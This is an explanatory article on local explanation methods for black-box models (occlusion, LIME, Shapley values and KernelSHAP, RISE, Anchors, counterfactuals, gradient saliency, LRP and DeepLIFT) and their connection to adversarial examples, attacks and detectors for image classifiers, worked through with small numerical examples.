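# Local explanations of black-box models and their use against adversarial examples

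## What are a local explanation and an adversarial example?

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Research on the two began separately. Researchers developed explanation methods for people who needed to check, debug or contest the decisions of models in medicine, finance and criminal justice. Adversarial examples were studied in computer security, where researchers had demonstrated them against spam filters by 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Since about 2018, researchers have also used explanations to flag adversarial examples and to train models that are harder to fool.

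### One photograph and its attribution map

GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1) is a neural network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It receives a picture as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a probability for every category. In a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software library, the output for a photograph of a giant panda is 89.4% "giant panda", with "teddy" and "gibbon" next at 0.3% each.

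An attribution map gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Here the features are the colour values, and the tutorial combines the three scores at each pixel into one and displays the result as a heat map. On the panda, the high scores fall on the texture, the nose and the fur of the face. The tutorial's other photograph shows a fireboat spraying water. GoogLeNet's top answer is correct, at 32.6%, but the highest scores lie on the water cannons and the jets rather than the boat. This gives a developer reason to question whether the network would recognise a fireboat that isn't spraying water.

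*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual form of these scores. The model f turns an input x with n features into a number, such as the score for "panda". The input is compared with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. For photographs, the baseline is often a black picture, as in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method in the tutorial. Most methods aim for completeness, meaning that the feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

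Sarpong and Commey give a small example of a model that multiplies two numbers. Both numbers are 1, so the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each number gets a score of ½, because the output stays 0 if only one of them changes to 1. Against the baseline (1, 0), only the second number differs, so it gets the whole score of 1. Both results are correct, but they answer different comparisons, so a heat map is hard to interpret without its baseline.

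A map shows where the important pixels are, but even a reader who knows the baseline learns very little from it about how the network uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the category "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same.

### A small change to the photograph

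Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a different photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every colour value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the new picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look alike to a person. It classified the added pattern on its own as "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

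Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to addition. Much of a neural network consists of units that multiply each input value by a weight and sum the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of n inputs by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 0.007, n at 150,528 and an invented m of 0.01, the shift is about 10.5, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero on the sum, because its increases and decreases tend to cancel. This is why the definition includes the words "on purpose". Networks that cope well with random noise can still fail when an attacker computes a change of the same size.

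### Black-box, local and post-hoc

Papers on both subjects use the term "black-box model", but not always with the same meaning. In the wide sense, it is a model whose reasoning people cannot understand by inspecting it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses the term this way and explicitly sets aside whether the person seeking an explanation can query the model at will. In this sense, a deep network is a black box even to engineers who have all its parameters. In the strict sense, a black-box model is one that a person can use only by giving it inputs and getting outputs. NIST uses this sense in its term "black-box attacks".

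Rudin counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Pedreschi (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, likewise lists "not comprehensible" and "secret" together. By these definitions, even a formula short enough to fit on a card would be a black box to outsiders if it were proprietary.

Using "black-box" in two senses causes practical confusion. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, refers to the black-box nature of neural networks but computes explanations from the network's gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input value. Someone who can only query a model over the internet does not have those gradients. Calling that kind of access "query-only" avoids the confusion.

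A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't change the model. Other models need no separate explanation because people can follow their workings directly. In Rudin's example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 factors as input. A list of three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well, and people can read the rules to see why it made a given prediction.

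Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this type. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes, and this is never complete. The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities such as ages and prior convictions. For photographs, Rudin grants that deep learning greatly improves performance and that interpretability is much harder to define, though designers can build in some forms of it.

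Explanations can also be global or local. According to *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), a global explanation describes the overall logic of the model and holds for any input, while a local one gives the reasons for the decision on a specific input. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, the whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one applicant's data took through it is a local one. Nobody can write out a comparable global explanation of a deep network, which is much of the appeal of local methods. Some of these, such as LIME and methods that estimate Shapley values, only need to query the model, while others need its gradients or internal activations.

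### The definition and the budget

For the formal definition of an adversarial example, let f(x) now stand for the class that the model chooses for the input x, let y be the correct class, and let d be the change that the attacker adds. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks a wrong class t in advance, and f(x + d) must equal t. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Definitions vary slightly. Bhusal and colleagues require the output to differ from the model's answer on the unaltered input rather than from the correct label. The two definitions differ when the model was already wrong on the unaltered input. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in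 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a classifier with 80% accuracy is wrong on a fifth of its inputs without any change.

Carlini and Wagner describe three commonly used norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much.

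A typical L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. The budget therefore lets every value move by up to 8 of the original steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and the attacker may move all the values at once. The norms rank the same changes very differently:

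| Change to a 224-by-224 colour image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 | 50,176 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

A suitable budget depends on the data. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either ink or paper, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25. A simple classifier then got 99.9% of the images wrong, although people could still read the digits easily. None of the norms measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner admit, and some attacks ignore them. For example, NIST describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and are visible without looking suspicious.

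### Attacks and attackers

Three attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each input value increases the model's error, then moves every value in that direction by the full budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the image back within the budget after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to alter the classification.

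PGD's reputation rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, and the errors it reached were very close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much larger errors. Rare, more damaging changes could still exist that following gradients would not find.

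How effective a defence looks can depend on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images, which showed that adversarial examples still existed and the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

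The attacker's knowledge matters as much. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most send it queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and NIST treats it as part of the white-box case. A detector that performs well against standard PGD may have been tested only against attackers who did not know it existed.

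Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate its gradients from the scores it returns, and recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create adversarial examples, and send them to the real target, since adversarial examples frequently transfer from one model to another. Real criminals may use neither method. NIST cites an analysis of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

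### Defences, and how to score a detector

One kind of defence tries to make the model classify altered inputs correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached only 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, though this was a large advance in 2017.

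The other kind of defence is a detector, which flags an input as adversarial without trying to classify it correctly. The operator can then discard the input or pass it to a person. Some detectors learn from both normal and adversarial inputs, so they depend on the attacks available to their designers. Others, including PASA, set their thresholds from normal inputs alone. Attribution maps are an obvious thing for a detector to use, because Bhusal and colleagues found that the attribution scores for an attacked image have a visibly different distribution from those for the original.

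A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and flags everything above a threshold. Suppose four adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four adversarial inputs, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the true-positive rate to 100% but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

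Because the two rates move together, many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random normal one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the adversarial input has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. An operator who could tolerate no false alarms among these nine inputs would have to set the threshold at 0.7 or higher, and the detector would then miss half of the attacks.

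## How can a prediction be explained by querying the model alone?

Someone who can only query a model can find out which parts of an input mattered by changing the input and comparing the outputs. Most query-only methods do this by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which quantity to measure, and how to condense the results into a score for each feature.

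A model with three features is enough to show how far the scores can differ. Each of the features a, b and c equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and the output is

f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3ab.

The output is 0.9 with all three features present and 0.1 with none (the baseline output), which leaves a difference of 0.8 to explain. Feature a adds 0.5 regardless of the other features, and c has no effect. The remaining 0.3 appears only when a and b are both present, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide it. Someone who can only query the model doesn't see the formula, but can find that the output is 0.1 without a, 0.6 with a but not b, and 0.9 with both.

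### Removing one feature at a time

In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published one of the first explanation methods that worked with any kind of classifier. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe it, a feature's score is the model's prediction minus its average prediction when that feature takes other values. Leave-one-out is a simpler version with a single replacement value, the baseline:

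φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and x₋ᵢ is the input with that feature set to its baseline value. An input with n features needs n + 1 queries. In the worked example, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without a and to 0.6 without b, and stays at 0.9 without c. The scores are therefore 0.8, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.1 although there was only 0.8 to explain. Removing either a or b removes the 0.3 that depends on both, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

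Redundant features cause the opposite error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the result unchanged, so both get a score of zero, as if neither affected it.

Occlusion applies leave-one-out to regions of an image. The version that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tested in *RISE* covers a 64-by-64-pixel square and moves it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224 image the square has 21 positions in each direction, so a complete map takes 441 queries plus one for the original. That is a small number of queries, but occlusion shares leave-one-out's weakness with redundant features. If either wheel were enough for a network to recognise a bicycle, covering one wheel at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

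### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME removes many features of an input at once, in random combinations, and queries the model on each altered version. It uses the model's outputs to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one only around that input. The surrogate's weights are the explanation.

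LIME starts from features that a person can understand, even if the model uses others. For text, each feature is the presence or absence of a word, although the classifier may convert the words into long lists of numbers. For a photograph, the features are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.

LIME then creates random masks. A mask z′ is a list of ones and zeros that determines which features to keep. LIME randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones. It turns each mask into a real input z by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches, then queries the model on z.

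Inputs that resemble the original count for more. The weight of an altered input comes from the locality kernel

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance, such as the straight-line distance for images, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, the weight drops sharply as the altered input moves away from the original.

Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate g, which adds up a constant and one weight for each feature that is present. It looks for the weights that minimise

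Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum is a weighted least-squares loss over all the sampled masks. It measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model, with errors near the original input counting most. Ω is a sparsity penalty that keeps the explanation short. It is zero if at most K features have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected features.

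Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar" at 32%, "acoustic guitar" at 24% and "Labrador" at 21%. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches LIME selected for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

In the worked example there are only eight possible masks, so LIME can use each of them once. Let D² be the number of features removed, and leave out the sparsity penalty. At σ = 1, the full input has a weight of 1, an input with one feature missing has 0.37, one with two missing has 0.14, and the empty input has 0.05. The fitted weights depend on σ as follows:

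| Kernel width σ | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Very large | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

A very narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to the full input and the masks that remove one feature, so it reproduces leave-one-out. A very wide kernel gives all eight masks equal weight. The weight of b is then the average of its effect when a is present (0.3) and its effect when a is absent (0). All four rows are correct fits for their own neighbourhoods, and nothing in the model determines which neighbourhood to use. The surrogate can also be slightly wrong about the input it explains. At σ = 1, its output for the full input is 0.88 instead of 0.9. If the sparsity limit K were set to 1, b would disappear from the explanation.

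Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, using at most ten features for any one review. With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on the decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. These models were much simpler than the networks people want explained, so the test shows only that LIME works when a short, true explanation exists.

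Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a set of patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone isn't confined to any particular patch. They also note that a linear surrogate fails where the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs and showing the user the result. Running time was another constraint in 2016. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop using 5,000 samples, but explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about 10 minutes.

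### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. For explanations, the members are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Imagine that the features arrive one by one in a random order. The score of a feature is the average amount by which its arrival changes the output:

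φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Three features can be added in six orders. In three of these, *a* comes before *b*, so *a* adds 0.5 and *b* adds 0.3. In the other three, *b* comes first and adds nothing, and *a* then adds 0.8. The average contributions are 0.65 for *a*, 0.15 for *b* and 0 for *c*, which add up to 0.8.

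Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the same formula in a different way. They assumed that any group of features might contribute something beyond the contributions of its parts, and that the group's members share this extra amount equally, since it would not exist without each of them. They proved that the resulting scores are the Shapley values. Their scores are also sensible for "1 OR 1". If both values are unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a ¾ probability of being true. Learning that either value is 1 raises the probability to 1. This increase of ¼ is split equally, so each value gets ⅛.

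The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total difference in output (completeness).
- **Symmetry:** two features with identical effects get identical scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

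The worked example shows how the proof works. Apart from the constant, the model is the sum of two terms, 0.5a and 0.3ab. For 0.5a, b and c score 0 by the dummy axiom, so a gets the whole 0.5 by efficiency. For 0.3ab, c again scores 0, and a and b split the 0.3 equally by symmetry. By additivity, the total scores are 0.65 for a, 0.15 for b and 0 for c. As Sarpong and Commey explain, any table of outputs for sets of features can be broken down into terms of this type, so the axioms determine the scores for every model.

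Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this result to LIME. They considered all explanations made up of a constant plus one score for each feature present, and required three properties. Local accuracy means the explanation matches the model's output for the input in question. Missingness means an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's explanations have the same additive form, so unless they equal the Shapley values, they violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the worked example, the fitted output of 0.88 violates local accuracy. The paper named its scores SHAP values, for "Shapley additive explanations".

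The axioms determine the scores only once v(S) is fixed, so two people who accept all of them can still compute different scores if they simulate a feature's absence differently. A user of LIME may also prefer to give up local accuracy for a readable list of six words.

### KernelSHAP and the cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Three features have 8 subsets and 20 have 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features, and it is infeasible for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

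Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the scores from random samples. To score feature i, their algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random second input. It then combines the two inputs, taking the features before i in this order from the input being explained and the features after i from the random input. The algorithm queries the model on this mixture twice, once with each input's value for feature i, and records the difference between the two outputs. The average of many such differences approaches the Shapley value. In the worst case, bringing 99% of the scores to within 0.01 of their true values takes about 65,000 samples per feature. On small artificial data sets, about 1,000 gave reasonably accurate results. The number of samples needed per feature doesn't grow with the size of the input, but the algorithm has to repeat the sampling for every feature. On a set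 of medical records with 279 features, explaining a single prediction from one of their models took more than an hour on a laptop.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the scores together. It uses LIME's regression without the sparsity penalty and with a different kernel. A mask that keeps k of the n features has the weight

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of different masks that keep k features. The weight is infinite when the mask keeps everything or nothing. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on the original input and on the baseline, which guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the masks with these weights returns the exact Shapley values.

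With three features, the six masks between the two extremes each have a weight of ⅓. KernelSHAP then finds the three scores that add up to 0.8 and fit the six outputs with the smallest squared error. These scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0. The resulting surrogate is 0.15 too high on four of the masks and exact on the other two.

For larger inputs KernelSHAP queries only a sample of the masks, drawn at random according to their kernel weights. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that this works because most masks have too little weight to affect the result much. With 15 features, for example, a mask that keeps or removes a single feature weighs 1,716 times as much as one that keeps seven. Only 30 of the 32,766 masks keep or remove a single feature, but they account for a third of the total weight. In *An unexpected unity among methods for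 interpreting model predictions* (2016), the regression gave much more accurate estimates than random orders on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features.

### RISE and Anchors

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, dispenses with the surrogate. The score of a pixel is the model's average output over random masks that keep the pixel:

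score(pixel) = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | m keeps the pixel ],

where m is the mask and x ⊙ m is the image after masking. If each feature in the worked example stays with a probability of one half, a gets 0.75, b gets 0.5 and c gets 0.425. Feature c has a positive score although it does nothing, because 0.425 is the average output over all masks. A RISE map therefore ranks pixels but does not divide up the output as Shapley values do.

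Petsiuk and colleagues draw random grids of 7 by 7 cells, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift them by a random distance. If they masked pixels independently, the number of possible masks would be enormous, and small scattered changes could shift the output as an adversarial perturbation does, so the map would partly reflect the masking. In one example, ResNet50, an image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

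One comparison of these methods erased pixels from most to least important and averaged the probability that the network still gave to its original class. A lower average is better, because erasing the pixels that matter should make the probability drop sharply. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and occlusion 0.142. RISE used 8,000 masks per image and LIME 1,000, so part of the difference between them may come from the number of queries.

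Anchors replace scores with a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) motivate them in *Anchors* with the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier rated as positive. LIME gave "not" a positive weight. That is right for this sentence, but a reader might wrongly expect "not" to help in other sentences. An anchor is a set of conditions that holds the prediction fixed while everything else varies. Here the anchor is that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". Formally, a rule A is an anchor for the input x if

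P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95,

where f stands for the predicted class and z is a random variation of the input. For text, the variations replace other words with similar words of the same part of speech. When several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of all variations that satisfy the rule.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It queries the model further about the leading candidates until it identifies the most precise one with enough confidence. In one case, the anchor for a system that answers questions about pictures was the word "What". When asked "What floor is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog".

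Suppose the model in the worked example approves an application when its output is above 0.5. The rule "a is present" is then an anchor, since the output is 0.6 or 0.9 regardless of b and c. Feature b has a Shapley value of 0.15 but is not in the rule, because it raises the score without changing the decision. If the threshold were 0.7, the anchor would need both a and b.

### Counterfactual explanations

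A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that rejects a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. They intended such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and find out how to get a better one next time, none of which requires knowing how the model works.

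To find a counterfactual for the input x, they search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the size of the change. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their own search follows gradients, so a person with query-only access would have to estimate those or try out changes directly.

The counterfactual that the search finds depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict the first-year results of law students from their previous grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they searched for the changes that would make the predicted result average. With ordinary squared distance, the search set race to −0.3. When they restricted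 race to 0 or 1, it changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to an implausible 5.3. Adjusting for the spread of each variable gave a plausible grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4, again with the race changed to white. This showed that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that race had no effect, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the result. Wachter and colleagues recommend a default distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its variable, which tends to produce explanations that alter only a few variables.

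Searching for a counterfactual closely resembles searching for an adversarial example. It minimises a quantity with the same two parts as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Wachter and colleagues call the smallest change that fools an image classifier "a counterfactual by a different name". The changes serve different purposes, however. If the applicant's income really rises to £45,000 and the bank approves the loan, the model has made no mistake, whereas an attacker wants the model's answer to become wrong while the facts stay the same. Attackers therefore usually spread tiny changes over many values, while a useful counterfactual makes a few visible changes that could really happen. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so Wachter and colleagues did not consider counterfactuals reliable for photographs without further research.

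### Choices that remain open

Every removal method depends on its baseline, as the earlier example of two multiplied numbers showed. In the worked example, a would get the whole 0.8 if the reference input already contained b.

The method of masking also matters, because few models accept inputs with missing features. LIME greys out the missing patches of an image, while Anchors superimposes another image on them. For tables of data, a common choice is to fill the gaps with values from other people's records, but there is disagreement over how to do this when features are correlated. For example, a model might output the value of a, in a population where a and b are always equal and each is 1 for half of the people. For someone with a = b = 1, the output is 0.5 above the average, and the explanation divides this difference between a and b. KernelSHAP normally fills in each gap without regard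 to the known features, so it attributes 0.5 to a and nothing to b. The formal definition of SHAP instead uses the average output among people who share the known values. Knowing b then reveals a, so each is assigned 0.25.

Covert and colleagues argue for the formal definition because it is the only one consistent with the standard rules of probability. It also keeps to realistic inputs, whereas filling the gaps independently produces people with a = 1 and b = 0, who don't exist. But the formal definition can give credit to features the model ignores, which would mislead someone who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes. Filling the gaps independently is better for that purpose, despite the unrealistic inputs.

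Unless a method uses every mask, random sampling can make two runs on the same input give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME's surrogate involves several sources of uncertainty. More queries reduce the random part of the error, but not the part caused by a poorly chosen baseline or neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood is the hardest choice to justify. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as a linear fit to the model under one distribution of masks, so a different distribution can have a different best fit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* examined whether any reasonable kernel would give roughly the same scores as KernelSHAP's, and found that LIME's divides non-linear effects quite differently. Because of the axioms, KernelSHAP's users don't have to choose a kernel width, but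 the axioms don't make the explanation local in the everyday sense. With 15 features, half of the kernel's weight is on masks that remove more than half of the input.

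## How do gradients and internal activations explain a prediction?

Someone who has a network's parameters can compute an explanation much faster than someone who can only send queries. Methods that use the parameters work from the network's gradients or its internal activations, which are the numbers its units produce while processing an input. Like the query-only methods, they give post-hoc, local explanations. Many defences against adversarial examples rely on them because a defender usually has the parameters and may need an explanation for every input.

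### The input gradient

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a two-class model by the gradient of its predicted probability p at the input x₀:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

The gradient of the predicted probability gives one slope for each feature, and a positive slope means that slightly increasing the feature would raise the probability. One study applied this to a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. An epoxide, a group of three atoms in a ring, generally makes a molecule more mutagenic, and the gradient for this feature was usually positive. For steroids containing an epoxide, it was just below zero. Toxicologists had described this exception in 1983, but the method did not use their findings. An explanation of the model's overall behaviour would probably have missed the exception.

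Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to make saliency maps for an ImageNet classifier. The value of the map at a pixel is

M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂S_c / ∂x(pixel, colour)|,

where S_c is the score for class c before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input, gives all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from image labels and never from boxes. The largest slopes therefore tend to lie on the object, but only roughly.

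### Gradient times input

A slope measures how the output would change, which is different from how much a feature contributed to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is always (1.05, 10). For an investor who puts 10,000 into the first investment and 100 into the second, however, the first contributes 10,500 and the second only 1,000. Gradient times input gives these amounts:

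φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For the model 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3ab from the previous section, with all features at 1, the scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The 0.3ab term is counted twice, as in leave-one-out. Multiplying by the input also gives a score of 0 to any feature whose value is 0. If black has the value 0, a map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*.

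Saturation is a more serious problem. Most modern image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

If a network has a single input feature x, its output might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This can happen whenever an input contains more evidence than is needed to reach the maximum output.

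### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that the slope at a point has no direct relation to the value of the output there. Their method, LRP, starts with the output value and distributes it backwards through the network. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each unit i that feeds it the share

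Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. Suppose k has a relevance of 4 and receives 3 from one unit and −1 from another. The first unit gets 6 and the second −2, which add up to 4. Because every unit distributes exactly what it has, the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP, a common version of LRP, is identical to gradient times input if all the network's non-linear units are ReLUs. ε-LRP therefore also fails on the saturation example, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the constant 1 receives all the relevance. The proof covers only this version, whereas Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

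DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, addresses saturation by comparing the input with a reference input, which serves as the baseline. It runs the network on both and records how much each activation differs. For a non-linear unit with input z and output y, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the multiplier

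m = Δy / Δz,

where Δ is the difference from the reference. The multipliers combine across layers in the same way as slopes, and a feature's score is its combined multiplier times its own difference from the reference. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the quantity 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and x gets ½ × 2 = 1.

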